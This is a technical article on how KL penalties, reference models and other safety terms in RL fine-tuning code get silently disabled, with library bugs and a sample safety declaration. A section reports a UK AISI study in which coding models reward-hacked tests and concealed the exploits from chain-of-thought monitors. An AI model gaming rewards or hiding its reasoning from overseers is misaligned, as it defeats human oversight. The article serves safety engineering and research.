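# Catching Silently Disabled Safety Terms in Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Code

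## How RL fine-tuning works and where its safety terms sit

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning is a late stage of language model training. The model writes responses to a set of prompts, a program or a second model scores the responses, and an optimiser changes the first model's weights to make it more likely to write the kinds of response that scored well. AI companies use RL fine-tuning to train models to follow instructions, solve mathematics problems, write code and operate software tools.

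The score only approximates what people want from the model, and optimising hard for it tends to produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what they want. Developers therefore add safeguards to the training code. The best known is a penalty for moving away from a frozen earlier version of the model. Others deduct reward for harmful output, mix safety examples into the data, or limit what the scorer may read. A *safety term* is any part of the objective, reward, data or grading rules that is meant to limit drift or harm, or to keep the model's behaviour open to oversight. In code it is often just a coefficient, a flag or a line of arithmetic, and it can stop having any effect while the run finishes normally and its training curves look normal.

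### One training step

The model being trained is called the *policy*, written π_θ, where θ is its weights. In *Lecture 4* of an online course on post-training, Lambert breaks the loop of one common algorithm into nine steps, which come to five when the bookkeeping steps are merged into the others.

1. The policy writes one or more responses to each prompt, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Each response is a *rollout*.
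2. A *grader* gives each rollout a reward. The grader may be a short program that compares the final answer with a known one, or a reward model, which is a network that has learned from human comparisons to predict which response people would prefer.
3. The trainer runs the rollout's tokens back through the policy and records the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives each token. It runs the same tokens through the *reference model*, π_ref, a fixed model that is usually a copy of the policy from before RL began. The result is two rows of numbers, one number per token.
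4. The trainer combines the rewards and the log-probabilities into a single number, the loss. A mask leaves out the prompt and the padding, so that only tokens the policy wrote count.
5. Automatic differentiation works out how the loss changes with each weight, the optimiser moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers it, and the next batch begins.

Right after sampling, Lambert's loop computes and stores two sets of log-probabilities once, those of the reference model and those of the policy that generated the rollouts. It recalculates the current policy's log-probabilities at every update. All three sets have the same shape, so a program that mixes them up still runs.

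The log-probabilities also need to be reproducible. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) turned off dropout, a common training technique that disables random parts of a network on each pass. With dropout on, the same tokens get different log-probabilities each time, which makes any penalty that depends on them unreliable.

### The objective and its penalty

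Over many steps, the loop should maximise this quantity:

E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π_θ‖π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response from the policy, and r(x,y) is the reward. E takes the average over prompts and the policy's responses. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. It is the average of log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the policy's responses. It equals zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy puts more probability on text that the reference model would rarely produce. The divergence is multiplied by the coefficient β and subtracted from the reward, so at β = 0.05 a divergence of 10 lowers the reward by half a point. Lambert gives 0.01 to 0.1 as a typical range for β.

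The objective has an exact solution, which Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of the same course, derives:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward, and divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. If two responses differ by one point of reward, this multiplies the odds in favour of the better one by about 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1. At β = 0, nothing in the objective keeps the policy close to the reference model.

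*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early application of the method to language models, gave several reasons for the penalty. It keeps some variety in what the policy writes, keeps the text coherent and on topic, and stops the policy from leaving the range where the reward model's scores are valid. The last reason matters most for safety, because a reward model learns from a certain kind of text and its scores on very different text may mean little. Without the penalty, according to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), training can collapse onto a narrow set of responses that exploit the reward model's errors.

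Programmers put the penalty in either the reward or the loss. The older practice subtracts it from the reward. Each token's deduction is β times the difference between the two log-probabilities, and the grader's score usually arrives only at the last token, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. The trainer uses the deduction as a plain number and does not differentiate through it, so the penalty works by lowering the reward of rollouts that have drifted. The alternative adds β times an estimate of the divergence to the loss, and the trainer does differentiate through that term. Lambert's sample code uses `rewards = rewards - beta * per_token_kl` for the first and `loss = pg_loss + beta * per_token_kl` for the second. The signs differ because training increases rewards and decreases losses.

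### Estimating the divergence: k1, k2 and k3

An exact value for the divergence would need a sum over every response the policy could write, which is out of reach. Trainers estimate it from the sampled tokens instead. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post that RL libraries still cite, compared three formulas. With r standing for the ratio π_ref/π_θ on a sampled token (and no longer for the reward), they are:

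- k1 = log(π_θ/π_ref), which is the same as −log r
- k2 = ½(log(π_θ/π_ref))²
- k3 = r − 1 − log r

Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, A and B. If the policy gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2, while the reference model gives each 0.5, the true KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is 0.193 nats.

| Sampled token | k1 | k2 | k3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (80% of samples) | 0.470 | 0.110 | 0.095 |
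| B (20% of samples) | −0.916 | 0.420 | 0.584 |
| Average | 0.193 | 0.172 | 0.193 |

k1 has the right average but swings between positive and negative. Over a finite batch it can even come out below zero, which a real divergence never does, as Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*, point out. k2 is never negative but its average is off. k3 is never negative and its average is right.

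Schulman compared the three estimators on pairs of normal distributions. At a true divergence of 0.005, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, compared with 1.42 times for k2 and k3. k2's average was off by only 0.2% at that divergence, but by 25% at a true divergence of 0.5. k2 is therefore a good approximation only while the policy stays close to the reference model.

According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the k3 estimate is unbiased only on tokens sampled from the model being measured. On other tokens, the result is still non-negative and would plot as a plausible curve, but it no longer estimates the divergence. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) showed in *A Comedy of Estimators* that, for both k1 and k3, an unbiased estimate does not guarantee a correct gradient.

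### PPO, GRPO and adapters

Most of the code in later sections implements one of two algorithms. Both start from the *advantage*, a measure of how much better a rollout did than expected. They raise the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lower it for tokens with a negative one.

Rollouts take a lot of compute, so trainers often make several updates on one batch. After the first update, the policy differs slightly from the one that generated the batch. The *importance ratio*, a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it, corrects for this. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for RL in general. PPO multiplies the advantage by the importance ratio and clips the ratio to limit its effect. With the paper's clipping setting of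 0.2, once a token with a positive advantage is 20% more probable than at sampling time, the objective stops rewarding further increases. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty.

Clipping compares the policy with the version that generated the current batch, while the KL penalty compares it with a fixed reference model. Because clipping's point of comparison changes with every batch, a thousand updates can each stay within the clipping range and together move the policy far from where it started. Clipping also doesn't strictly bound a single update, since it removes the incentive to move the ratio further without constraining the ratio itself. For this reason, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) says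 clipping is not a safety guarantee.

PPO also trains a value model, a second network of similar size that predicts future reward to supply the "expected" part of the advantage. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use a value model. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO and sampled 64 responses to each question. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. GRPO adds the KL penalty, estimated with k3, to the loss so that it doesn't complicate the advantage calculation. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04. Many recent recipes deliberately omit the penalty, and TRL, a widely used open-source library, sets β to 0 by default, according to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation page.

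An *adapter* is a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen base model. The most common kind, LoRA, adds the product of two much thinner matrices to a large weight matrix, and training changes only the thin ones. With the adapter switched off, the network is the base model again and can serve as the reference model. A trainer can therefore compute both rows of log-probabilities with one set of weights in memory, which saves about 14 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters. This works only if the base model is the right reference and the adapter is off during the reference pass.

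### Safety terms outside the KL penalty

Some safety terms are further deductions from the reward. For example, a classifier might score each rollout for harmful content, and the trainer would subtract a multiple of that score. Huang and colleagues gave a fixed score of −1 to any response that lacked an end-of-text token. Their rule concerned length and valid scoring, not harm, but a safety deduction can take the same simple form. A deduction's effect depends on the surrounding code. Under GRPO, a deduction that is equal for every rollout in a group disappears when the trainer subtracts the group's average.

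Other restraints come from the training data. A team may include prompts that the model should refuse, or ordinary text that helps it keep what it already knows. According to Lambert, the objective for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, included a separately weighted reward for assigning high probability to pretraining text. The term was meant to reverse drops in performance on public language benchmarks. A term like this works only if the data loader draws the examples.

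Rules about what a grader may see are the hardest safety terms to recognise, because they appear nowhere in the objective. Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and overseers read it for signs of misbehaviour. If the grader also reads it, training can favour reasoning that scores well over reasoning that reflects how the model reached its answer. To avoid this, developers can remove the reasoning before sending the text to the grader. The safety term is then string-handling code, and if that code fails to recognise where the reasoning ends, the grader can see the reasoning and still return rewards as before.

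### Silent faults

A *silent fault* raises no error and leaves the usual training metrics looking normal. During the main training of BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, the copies of its weights on different GPUs drifted apart while the loss curve looked healthy. According to *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), it took ten days for anyone to notice the fault and four more to diagnose and fix it. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes checks at Amazon on the training of newly released models, which found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. The paper notes that a falling loss shows only that the model is fitting the tokens it receives, which may be the wrong ones.

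Faults like these are mostly in the code around the model, which also contains the safety terms. *torchtest2* (2026), a paper on a tool that tests PyTorch models before training, examined 18 silent errors from Jiang and colleagues' public collection. It found that such a tool could not detect 15 of them, which were in places like the training loop, the data loader and the distributed-training software.

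RL makes a failed restraint harder to notice, because the metric that everyone watches can improve when the restraint fails. Ziegler and colleagues found that letting the policy move further from its starting point led to higher reward but less natural text. In two of Huang and colleagues' runs with a small model, the divergence reached about 50 and 85. Both runs ended with higher total reward than the others, even after the penalty was subtracted, yet a GPT model acting as judge preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. Some of the output ran whole sentences together without spaces. The penalty was on in those runs but was too weak. If it were missing altogether, the reward curve would presumably not reveal the problem either.

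The loss is not much help in detecting a missing penalty either. In GRPO as *DeepSeekMath* defines it, the advantages in a group add up to zero, so on the first update of a batch, when every importance ratio is 1, the reward part of the loss is zero however well the policy is doing. The rest of the loss is β times the estimated divergence, which is also zero at the start of training because the policy and the reference model are still the same. A correct run and a run with no penalty therefore start with the same loss.

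There is also no correct output to compare with. Testers call a source of correct answers a *test oracle*, and *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) describes its absence as a basic difficulty with silent bugs, since what counts as correct depends on the function, the input and the context. RL results also vary by chance. Ziegler and colleagues saw runs with the same β but different random seeds end at quite different divergences, so an odd final value is weak evidence of a bug.

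Correct code can also produce a reading that looks wrong. Lambert's list of common silent bugs includes using stored log-probabilities where the code needs fresh ones, which keeps the importance ratio near 1, so clipping never acts. A correct run that makes a single update on each batch gives the same reading.

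## Deciding which safety terms must be on

A run with no KL penalty may have a bug or may be working as its developers intended, and the code and curves can look the same either way. Someone has to write down whether a safety term should be on before anyone can check it. Whether the KL penalty should be on isn't obvious, because many published recipes leave it out.

### Recipes that drop the penalty and recipes that keep it

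Most recipes without the penalty train on *verifiable rewards*, which come from a program that checks the answer, for example by comparing it with a known number or running unit tests. Lambert's *Lecture 5* lists three: Magistral, Skywork OR-1 and Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open project that applied ordinary PPO and simple rule-based rewards to a base model. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, which gives TRL settings for reproducing published work, sets β to 0 for two variants of GRPO: DAPO, which has a looser upper clipping limit, and GSPO, which computes one importance ratio for a whole response.

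TRL's developers had similar reasons for their default. Hugging Face cites several studies, including Open-Reasoner-Zero, in which GRPO worked without the penalty, and notes that leaving it out has become common practice. Omitting it also saves memory and time, since the trainer no longer needs a reference model.

Other recipes keep the KL penalty, with very different coefficients. The index lists 0.001 for the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and INTELLECT-2. Open-instruct, Ai2's training code, applies a fixed β of 0.05 in the loss, according to Lambert. A mathematics example from OpenRLHF, another open-source library, uses 0.00001, 5,000 times less than open-instruct. These numbers aren't strictly comparable, because reward scales and estimators differ, but they show that a reader learns little from knowing the KL penalty is on without also knowing its coefficient.

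Lambert reports that developers who train models on long tasks with tools, often on slightly outdated rollouts, are bringing back the reference penalty for stability, and gives Cursor's Composer 2 as an example.

Published reports don't always make clear what the developers intended. In *Q&A 3*, Lambert notes that the report on the Kimi K3 model never mentions KL in its RL objective, and he calls such "quiet omission" the default at the frontier. The *Paper Index* cites the GSPO paper for its clipping values, but a comment on a GitHub pull request for its zero KL coefficient. An engineer who copies a published recipe may therefore leave out a term without knowing whether the developers left it out on purpose.

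### How an inherited default removes the penalty

In version 0.14.0, TRL's GRPO trainer had a default β of 0.04, the value from *DeepSeekMath*, according to Hugging Face's documentation. By version 0.22.1 the default was 0, and the *TRL documentation* still gives 0 for the current release. The quick-start script in both versions leaves β unset, so an engineer who started from the 0.14.0 script and later upgraded would lose the KL penalty without editing the script.

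The upgrade would also remove the most obvious clue, the KL divergence curve on the dashboard. Hugging Face lists KL divergence among the logged metrics for version 0.14.0 without conditions, but says version 0.22.1 logs it only if β is nonzero. A missing curve is easier to overlook than one that drops to zero.

Changes like this spread to other software. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0*, a post about the library's first stable release, reports three million downloads a month. It says that breaking changes, including changed defaults, immediately affected Unsloth and Axolotl, two projects built on TRL. Unsloth's *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation* also lists a default of 0. EasyDeL, a separate library with its own GRPO trainer, defaults to 0.04, so moving an otherwise identical script between libraries can switch the penalty on or off.

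In verl, a library for large RL runs, `use_kl_loss` puts the penalty in the loss and `use_kl_in_reward` puts it in the reward. Both are off by default, according to verl's *Config Explanation*, updated in October 2026. A comment beside the first reads "True for GRPO", but the algorithm is a separate setting, so a user who selects GRPO must also turn on the penalty. The default file still sets `kl_loss_coef: 0.001` and an estimator, so a reviewer who searches it for "kl" will find a plausible coefficient that has no effect while `use_kl_loss` is off. The same page gives two values for the in-reward penalty's coefficient, 0.005 in the sample file and 0.001 in the description below it.

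Huawei Cloud's training service uses the same setting names as verl, but its documentation lists `use_kl_loss` as on by default. Training with a configuration file that omits this setting would therefore apply the KL penalty on Huawei's service but not in verl.

OpenRLHF sets the KL coefficient with the flag `--algo.kl.init_coef`. Its main PPO example passes 0.01, and the comments below the example say to use 0 to run without a reference model. According to OpenRLHF's *Common CLI Options*, version 0.10.2 reorganised all the flags and removed the old names. Anyone upgrading has to carry dozens of settings across by hand, and if they forget the KL flag, the library's default applies. Values that users don't set themselves can damage a model. The same page reports that in earlier versions, users who chose the Muon optimiser also trained some weights with Adam, which silently used Muon's learning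 rate of 0.02. This ruined the model's pretrained embeddings within about 100 steps.

The fix takes little effort. A team should set every safety coefficient explicitly, even when it matches the default, and record the library version and the values the program actually used.

### Whether the penalty protects anything

The case for the penalty is strongest when the grader is a learned reward model. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, give the standard argument that a policy trained only to maximise such a reward can exploit flaws in the grader (reward hacking) and drift away from a trusted starting model. The two high-divergence runs by Huang and colleagues fit this account, since they earned high reward but produced poor summaries.

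A program that compares a number with the right answer gives the model fewer errors to exploit. A viewer of Lambert's course suggested that this is why training on verifiable rewards usually omits the penalty, and Lambert largely agreed. While working on Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe, his team had found that models could learn mathematics from verifiable rewards without getting worse at unrelated tasks.

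The argument depends on the checker testing what its developers care about. Comparing a number with the right answer comes close to that. Unit tests are a weaker check because code can pass them without solving the problem. An experiment on this kind of task shows that the penalty may not help much there either.

In June 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published a preliminary study of KL penalties and reward hacking. They trained open-weight models on coding problems in an environment with three known flaws, which the system prompt described and asked the model not to exploit. The task reward depended only on passing the tests, and the researchers kept only problems that the model solved less than 2% of the time, so exploiting a flaw was by far the easiest way to earn the reward. They ran the same training with and without a KL penalty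 (β = 0.02), and used a language model to judge whether each chain of thought matched the output. They called mismatched reasoning *unfaithful*, for example when the model wrote about solving the problem and then submitted an exploit.

The models learned to hack with or without the penalty, but they were less open about it with the penalty. In all three seeds with Olmo-3-32b, the model described the hacks it used without the penalty, and adding the penalty made its reasoning less faithful. In the one seed run with Qwen-2.5-32b, the rate of unfaithful reasoning rose from about 70% without the penalty to nearly 100% with it.

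The researchers think the penalty suppresses text that reveals the exploit. The reference model's reasoning about a coding problem describes solving it honestly, so words that describe an exploit have a low probability under that model, and each one adds a small penalty. If the policy can carry out the exploit without writing about it first, it can avoid these penalties and keep the reward. Consistent with this explanation, the divergence on reasoning tokens was much lower in runs with unfaithful reasoning than in runs with faithful reasoning. When UK AISI applied the penalty only to the final code, the rate of unfaithful reasoning fell by only about half, so pressure on the reasoning tokens probably isn't the whole cause.

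The KL penalty made up only about 2–3% of the total loss, so a small coefficient can still change behaviour considerably. But the setting was narrow, because the same three easy hacks worked on every problem, which makes them unusually easy to learn without reasoning about them. The researchers also don't know whether leading labs use a KL penalty in comparable training. However, the hacks came from environments that Anthropic had used in production. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini could almost always come up with known exploits without written reasoning.

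Models that hacked openly, with faithful reasoning, behaved badly about three times as often on separate misalignment tests as models that hacked with unfaithful reasoning. When UK AISI deducted 0.5 for unfaithful reasoning, against a reward of 4 for a successful hack, the reasoning became almost entirely faithful. However, this penalty requires the grader to read the chain of thought, which many developers try to avoid, and the researchers were unsure what else such training might do.

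More KL penalty is not always safer, but with a learned reward model, the penalty should be on unless someone can give a reason to leave it out. If overseers rely on reading the chain of thought, the team also has to decide which tokens the penalty covers.

### Changes that a checker must allow

Some recipes replace the reference model during training because a fixed one increasingly holds the policy back as it improves. Liu and colleagues describe how ProRL, a recipe for unusually long RL runs, keeps the penalty but periodically resets the reference model. They treat ProRL as evidence that the penalty still prevents overfitting and keeps long runs stable, in contrast to DAPO, which removed it to improve performance.

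TRL offers a gradual version, which is off by default. With `sync_ref_model` on, the trainer updates the reference model every 512 steps, by default, using this rule from Hugging Face:

π_ref = α·π_θ + (1 − α)·π_ref_prev

The default α is 0.6, so each update moves the reference model 60% of the way to the current policy. At α = 1, each update fully resets the reference model to the current policy. maxent-grpo's *Source code for maxent_grpo.config.grpo* shows another option, in which the reference model follows a moving average of the policy's weights.

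After a full reset the divergence falls to zero and then climbs again, so a healthy run produces a sawtooth curve. A checker that requires the reference weights never to change would raise a false alarm at every reset. Turning that check off would be worse, because accidental changes to the reference model would go unnoticed. The checker therefore needs the reset schedule. If the declaration allows a reset at step 500, the checker should accept a change at that step but flag one at step 501.

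Resets weaken the penalty because it then measures only how far the policy has moved since the last reset. A long run can therefore end far from its starting point without ever showing a large divergence. Teams that use resets should keep the original model and also measure the divergence from it.

β can also change on purpose. Early RL fine-tuning of language models used a controller that adjusted β to keep the divergence near a target. Lambert gives its rule:

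e_t = clip((KL_t − KL_target)/KL_target, −0.2, 0.2)

β_{t+1} = β_t·(1 + K_β·e_t)

The relative error e_t stays within ±0.2, so with K_β = 0.1, β changes by at most 2% per update. If the divergence stays at least 20% below the target for 500 updates, β shrinks to about 1/24,000 of its starting value. The penalty then almost vanishes even though the controller is working as designed. If a run uses such a controller, its declaration should give a lower limit for β as well as a starting value.

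### A declaration for one run

Suppose a team plans 2,000 steps of GRPO on coding tasks. Unit tests score the code, a learned reward model scores the accompanying explanation, and overseers read the chain of thought for signs of cheating. The team's declaration might look like this, with illustrative numbers.

| Safety term | Expected state | Coefficient | Permitted exceptions | Check | Who may change it |
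| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KL penalty on the answer | On | β = 0.02, fixed, in the loss | None | Double β in a test and confirm that the KL part of the loss doubles | Run lead and safety reviewer together |
| KL penalty on the reasoning | Off on purpose | 0 | None | Confirm that the KL mask leaves out the reasoning and keeps every answer token | Safety reviewer |
| Reference model | Frozen copy of the starting model | None | Full reset to the current policy at steps 500, 1,000 and 1,500 | Compare a hash of the weights with the expected one at every step | Run lead and safety reviewer together |
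| Deduction for harmful content | On for every rollout | 1.0 × classifier score | None | Insert a known harmful response and confirm that its advantage falls | Safety reviewer |
| Prompts the model should refuse | On | 5% of prompts | 4–6% over any 100 batches | Count the prompts that leave the data loader | Data lead and safety reviewer together |
| Reasoning hidden from the graders | On | None | A separate monitor may read it but may not affect the reward | Put a marker string in the reasoning and search the graders' input for it | Safety reviewer |

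The second row records the team's decision to exclude the reasoning. Without it, a later reader couldn't tell whether the exclusion was deliberate or a mistake in the mask. The row should link to the reason for the decision, which here is the UK AISI result.

The declaration should list the coefficients that take effect. In verl, the effective β in the loss is `kl_loss_coef` if `use_kl_loss` is true and 0 otherwise, so comparing the declared 0.02 with `kl_loss_coef` alone would miss a penalty that is off. The test in the first row needs a policy that has already moved away from the reference, because the KL term starts at zero and doubling it then would change nothing.

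The permitted range for the share of refusal prompts is based on how much that share varies by chance. If the loader picks each prompt at random, with a 5% chance of a refusal prompt, the share over 100 batches of 128 prompts (12,800 in total) will almost always be within 0.6 percentage points of 5%. A share below 4% therefore suggests a fault in the loader rather than chance variation.

The last column keeps the run lead from changing any of these terms alone. Weakening a safety term can raise the reward, and the run lead's work may well be judged by it. Before changing a term during the run, the team should record in the declaration the new value, the step when it takes effect and the reason. The checker can then test the run against the new value, and nobody has to silence an alarm.

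## Missing and wrong reference models

Even with the right β, a run penalises the policy for moving away from the wrong distribution if the reference log-probabilities come from the wrong model, or from the right model given the wrong input. If they come from the policy itself, there is no penalty.

The KL divergence at the first step exposes many of these faults. It should start at zero, apart from rounding error, and rise once training begins. A first reading well above zero means the two sets of log-probabilities come from different models or different inputs. If the divergence is still exactly zero after hundreds of updates, the trainer is probably comparing the policy with itself.

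### An adapter that stays on

In TRL issue 2781, *NashMD trainer sampling policy wrong*, the GitHub user zhourunlong reported a fault in TRL's trainer for Nash-MD. This method trains the policy to write responses that a judge prefers to an opponent's. The opponent is a mixture of the policy and the reference model, which ties the contest to the starting point. With α as the weight on the reference model, a geometric mixture gives each token a probability proportional to

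π_θ^(1−α) · π_ref^α

If π_ref is really π_θ, the exponents add up to one and the mixture is just the policy, whatever the value of α.

That happened in TRL 0.13.0 when someone trained an adapter without supplying a separate reference model. The function that generates responses contains the line `ref_model = model if self.ref_model is None else self.ref_model`, so it used the policy's own network as the reference. This would have been correct with the adapter off. The helper function that prepares a model for generation has an `is_peft_model` flag that turns the adapter off (PEFT is Hugging Face's adapter library), but the trainer never set it, so the adapter stayed on.

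The output would look normal. The policy and the mixture each sample at random, so their responses differ even when the two are the same model. The judge should prefer each about half the time, as it would early in a healthy run.

zhourunlong proposed passing the flag. Judging by the code quoted in the issue, that may not be enough. Both halves of the mixture use one set of weights, and the function keeps both in use while it generates. If the flag switches the adapter off for that whole block, the policy half loses its adapter too, and the mixture becomes the reference model mixed with itself. A safer fix switches the adapter off just before each reference pass and back on straight afterwards.

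The same mistake in a KL penalty, which can happen in several ways, would make the divergence exactly zero for the whole run. PyTorch's *disable_adapter* page describes a function that sets `disabled` to true on every module in the network that has both that attribute and a callable `adapter_params`. It skips modules that lack either one, so a custom adapter layer could stay on without raising an error. The function is also a Python context manager, so it takes effect only inside a `with` block, and a bare call does nothing.

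The KL metric is a better place to look for this fault than the loss, because a loss of zero can be normal. In the forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, a run logged losses of 0.0 while its gradient norm stayed between about 0.06 and 0.12, and a respondent concluded that the run was working as designed. With β at 0.04 and a divergence of 0.0005, the KL part of the loss is 0.00002, which rounds to zero at four decimal places. The KL metric needs enough digits that a small divergence does not round to zero.

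### What switching an adapter off returns

Switching an adapter off returns the base model, which is the right reference only if the adapter had no effect when RL began. A new LoRA adapter meets this condition because one of its two matrices normally starts at zero. But many teams first train the adapter with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to imitate example responses, and then continue training the same adapter with RL. Switching the adapter off then removes the supervised fine-tuning too, so the penalty pulls the policy towards the base model instead of the fine-tuned model that RL started from.

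TRL's GRPO trainer acquired this problem through a one-line change in pull request 2818, *GRPO + PEFT + vLLM* by winglian (2025). The pull request was mainly about merging adapter weights into the base model so that vLLM, a fast text-generation engine, could use them. It also changed the test that decides whether to make a separate reference model:

- Before: `elif peft_config is None`
- After: `elif not is_peft_model(model)`

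`peft_config` holds the settings for a new adapter, so an engineer who passes in a model that already has an adapter leaves `peft_config` empty. Under the old test, the trainer then made a separate reference model by copying the whole initial model, including its adapter. Under the new test, the trainer made no copy if the model had an adapter, and instead switched the adapter off to get the reference. A maintainer commented on the line that it adds support for models already wrapped by PEFT. This works for a wrapped model with a new adapter, but for one with a trained adapter it replaces a correct reference with a wrong one. TRL's maintainers merged the change on 13 February 2025.

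Suppose the base model refuses a harmful prompt 10% of the time, and supervised fine-tuning raises this to 99%. If the grader gives refusing and complying the same reward, the best policy under the objective copies the reference model. With the fine-tuned model as the reference, which is the correct choice, the policy keeps refusing 99% of the time. With the base model as the reference, the penalty pushes the refusal rate down towards 10%. At β = 0.05, refusing would then have to earn about 0.34 more reward than complying to keep the rate at 99%. A grader that only checks mathematics or code does not provide this difference.

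In this example the divergence on that prompt starts at about 2.2 nats instead of zero. The dashboard shows an active penalty with a plausible curve, so someone who checks only that the KL metric exists and isn't zero would approve the run.

Later versions of TRL fix the problem. If the model already has an adapter, the 2026 version of Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py* adds a second one called `ref` and copies the first adapter's weights into it before training starts. For the reference pass, the trainer switches to `ref` if it exists and otherwise turns adapters off. This uses little extra memory because only the adapter is duplicated.

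The copying code looks up the original adapter by the name `default`. While reviewing pull request 2818, a PEFT maintainer had pointed out in another context that adapters can have other names. If no adapter is called `default`, the lookup raises an error, so this failure isn't silent. According to a comment further down the same file, switching the adapter off returns the initial model, but that is now true only for new adapters. A reviewer therefore has to read the code that runs the reference pass rather than rely on its comments.

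Other libraries may have the same problem. In verl pull request 4673, HollowMan6 (2025) proposed computing reference log-probabilities on the Megatron training backend by temporarily disabling the LoRA layers, and noted that the FSDP backend already did this. The stated reason is that the base weights stay frozen and only the LoRA layers train. But the frozen base model isn't always the model that training starts from. According to verl's *RL(HF) algorithms with LoRA Support*, the setting `lora_adapter_path` loads a saved adapter for training in several stages. Unless verl treats a loaded adapter separately, a run that uses this setting would have the wrong reference.

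Axolotl also relies on adapter switching by default. With pull request 1060, *feat: enable trl's autounwrap*, it passes no reference model to TRL when training an adapter, and records this only in a debug-level log message, which normal log settings usually hide. Setting `rl_adapter_ref_model` makes Axolotl load a separate reference model.

One fix that works in any library is to merge the supervised fine-tuning adapter into the base model, save the result, and load it as the new base before starting RL with a new adapter. Switching off the new adapter then restores the fine-tuned model.

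The engineer also has to load the old adapter correctly before merging it. Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* lists loading a trained model with `get_peft_model()` instead of `PeftModel.from_pretrained` as a common error, because `get_peft_model()` creates a new adapter. After this mistake, the policy and the reference model are both the base model, so their divergence starts at zero, as it would if the adapter had loaded correctly. Comparing the two therefore can't reveal the error. The engineer has to compare the reference weights with the intended ones, as a later section describes.

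### References loaded from a recorded path

Runs without adapters can also end up with the wrong reference. The 2026 trainer in Hugging Face's TRL reads the model's name or path from its configuration and loads the reference model from there, instead of copying the policy's weights from memory.

Suppose a script loads a base model, merges a supervised fine-tuning adapter into it in memory and passes the result to the trainer for full fine-tuning. The configuration still has the base model's name, so the trainer would load the base model as the reference. The same would happen if the script loaded other weights into the model by hand. In both cases, as with the adapter fault, the first KL reading would be above zero. These cases follow from the code, not from reports of failed runs.

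Even before pull request 2818, TRL could give a wrapped model with a trained adapter the base model as its reference. This could happen under DeepSpeed ZeRO-3, which splits a model's weights across GPUs, because the trainer loaded the reference by name before it checked for adapters. The trainer copy that Hui-design (2025) published in *R1-Video-fixbug* preserves this earlier logic.

To avoid this, the script should save the exact starting model to disk and load the policy from that directory. The path in the configuration then points to the right weights.

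### The right weights with the wrong input

Hui-design published that trainer copy to document a different fault. In February 2025, two projects that adapted GRPO to models with visual input, Open-R1-Video and open-r1-multimodal, computed the policy's log-probabilities with the video or image but the reference model's without it. Their code passed `**prompt_inputs`, which carries the visual data, to the policy but not to the reference model, which received only a placeholder where the video should have been. The argument was missing in two places because a separate line handled the case where the reference is the policy with its adapter disabled.

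The reference weights were correct, so a check on the weights would have passed. But the penalty compared a policy that received the video as input with a reference model that didn't. Words that depend on the video, such as the colour of a car, have a low probability under the reference model, so they would tend to get the largest penalties.

Hui-design noticed that the divergence didn't start at zero. The fix adds the missing argument to both calls. Open-R1-Video merged it on 23 February 2025, and Hui-design reported better performance afterwards. Hui-design expected only a modest effect because β was 0.04. That is reasonable here, though the UK AISI study shows that even a small penalty can matter.

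Text-only runs could have similar faults. If the trainer gives the reference model a different system prompt from the policy's, or cuts off a long prompt at a different point, the two models produce different log-probabilities even when their weights are the same.

### No reference model when β is zero

TRL pull request 2806, *GRPO - Do not load reference model when beta == 0* by ingambe (2025), stops the trainer from loading a reference model it won't use. Axolotl 2983 does the same, and Unsloth also loads no reference model at β = 0.

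The discussion of the TRL change was partly about whether anyone should train without the penalty. A maintainer, qgallouedec, asked for evidence that training without it gives good results. ingambe replied with a 15-minute run on eight consumer GPUs, using a toy reward for responses of about 20 characters. The maintainer answered that "the reward is definitely not the metric to monitor", since reward should rise anyway, and suggested reading the model's responses from a longer run on a real task. ingambe then trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on a mathematics task and got the expected results, but didn't have the hardware for a longer test.

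ingambe also argued that clipping the importance ratio and clipping the gradient help to prevent abrupt changes. Neither, however, limits the total distance from the starting model. The evidence in the thread doesn't show that the penalty is unnecessary, but the code change didn't depend on that. As ingambe pointed out, the loss is equivalent for anyone who already uses β = 0.

When TRL's maintainers merged the change on 18 February 2025, β was 0 only in runs where someone had set it to 0. After the default became 0, every script that left β unset also took the β = 0 code path.

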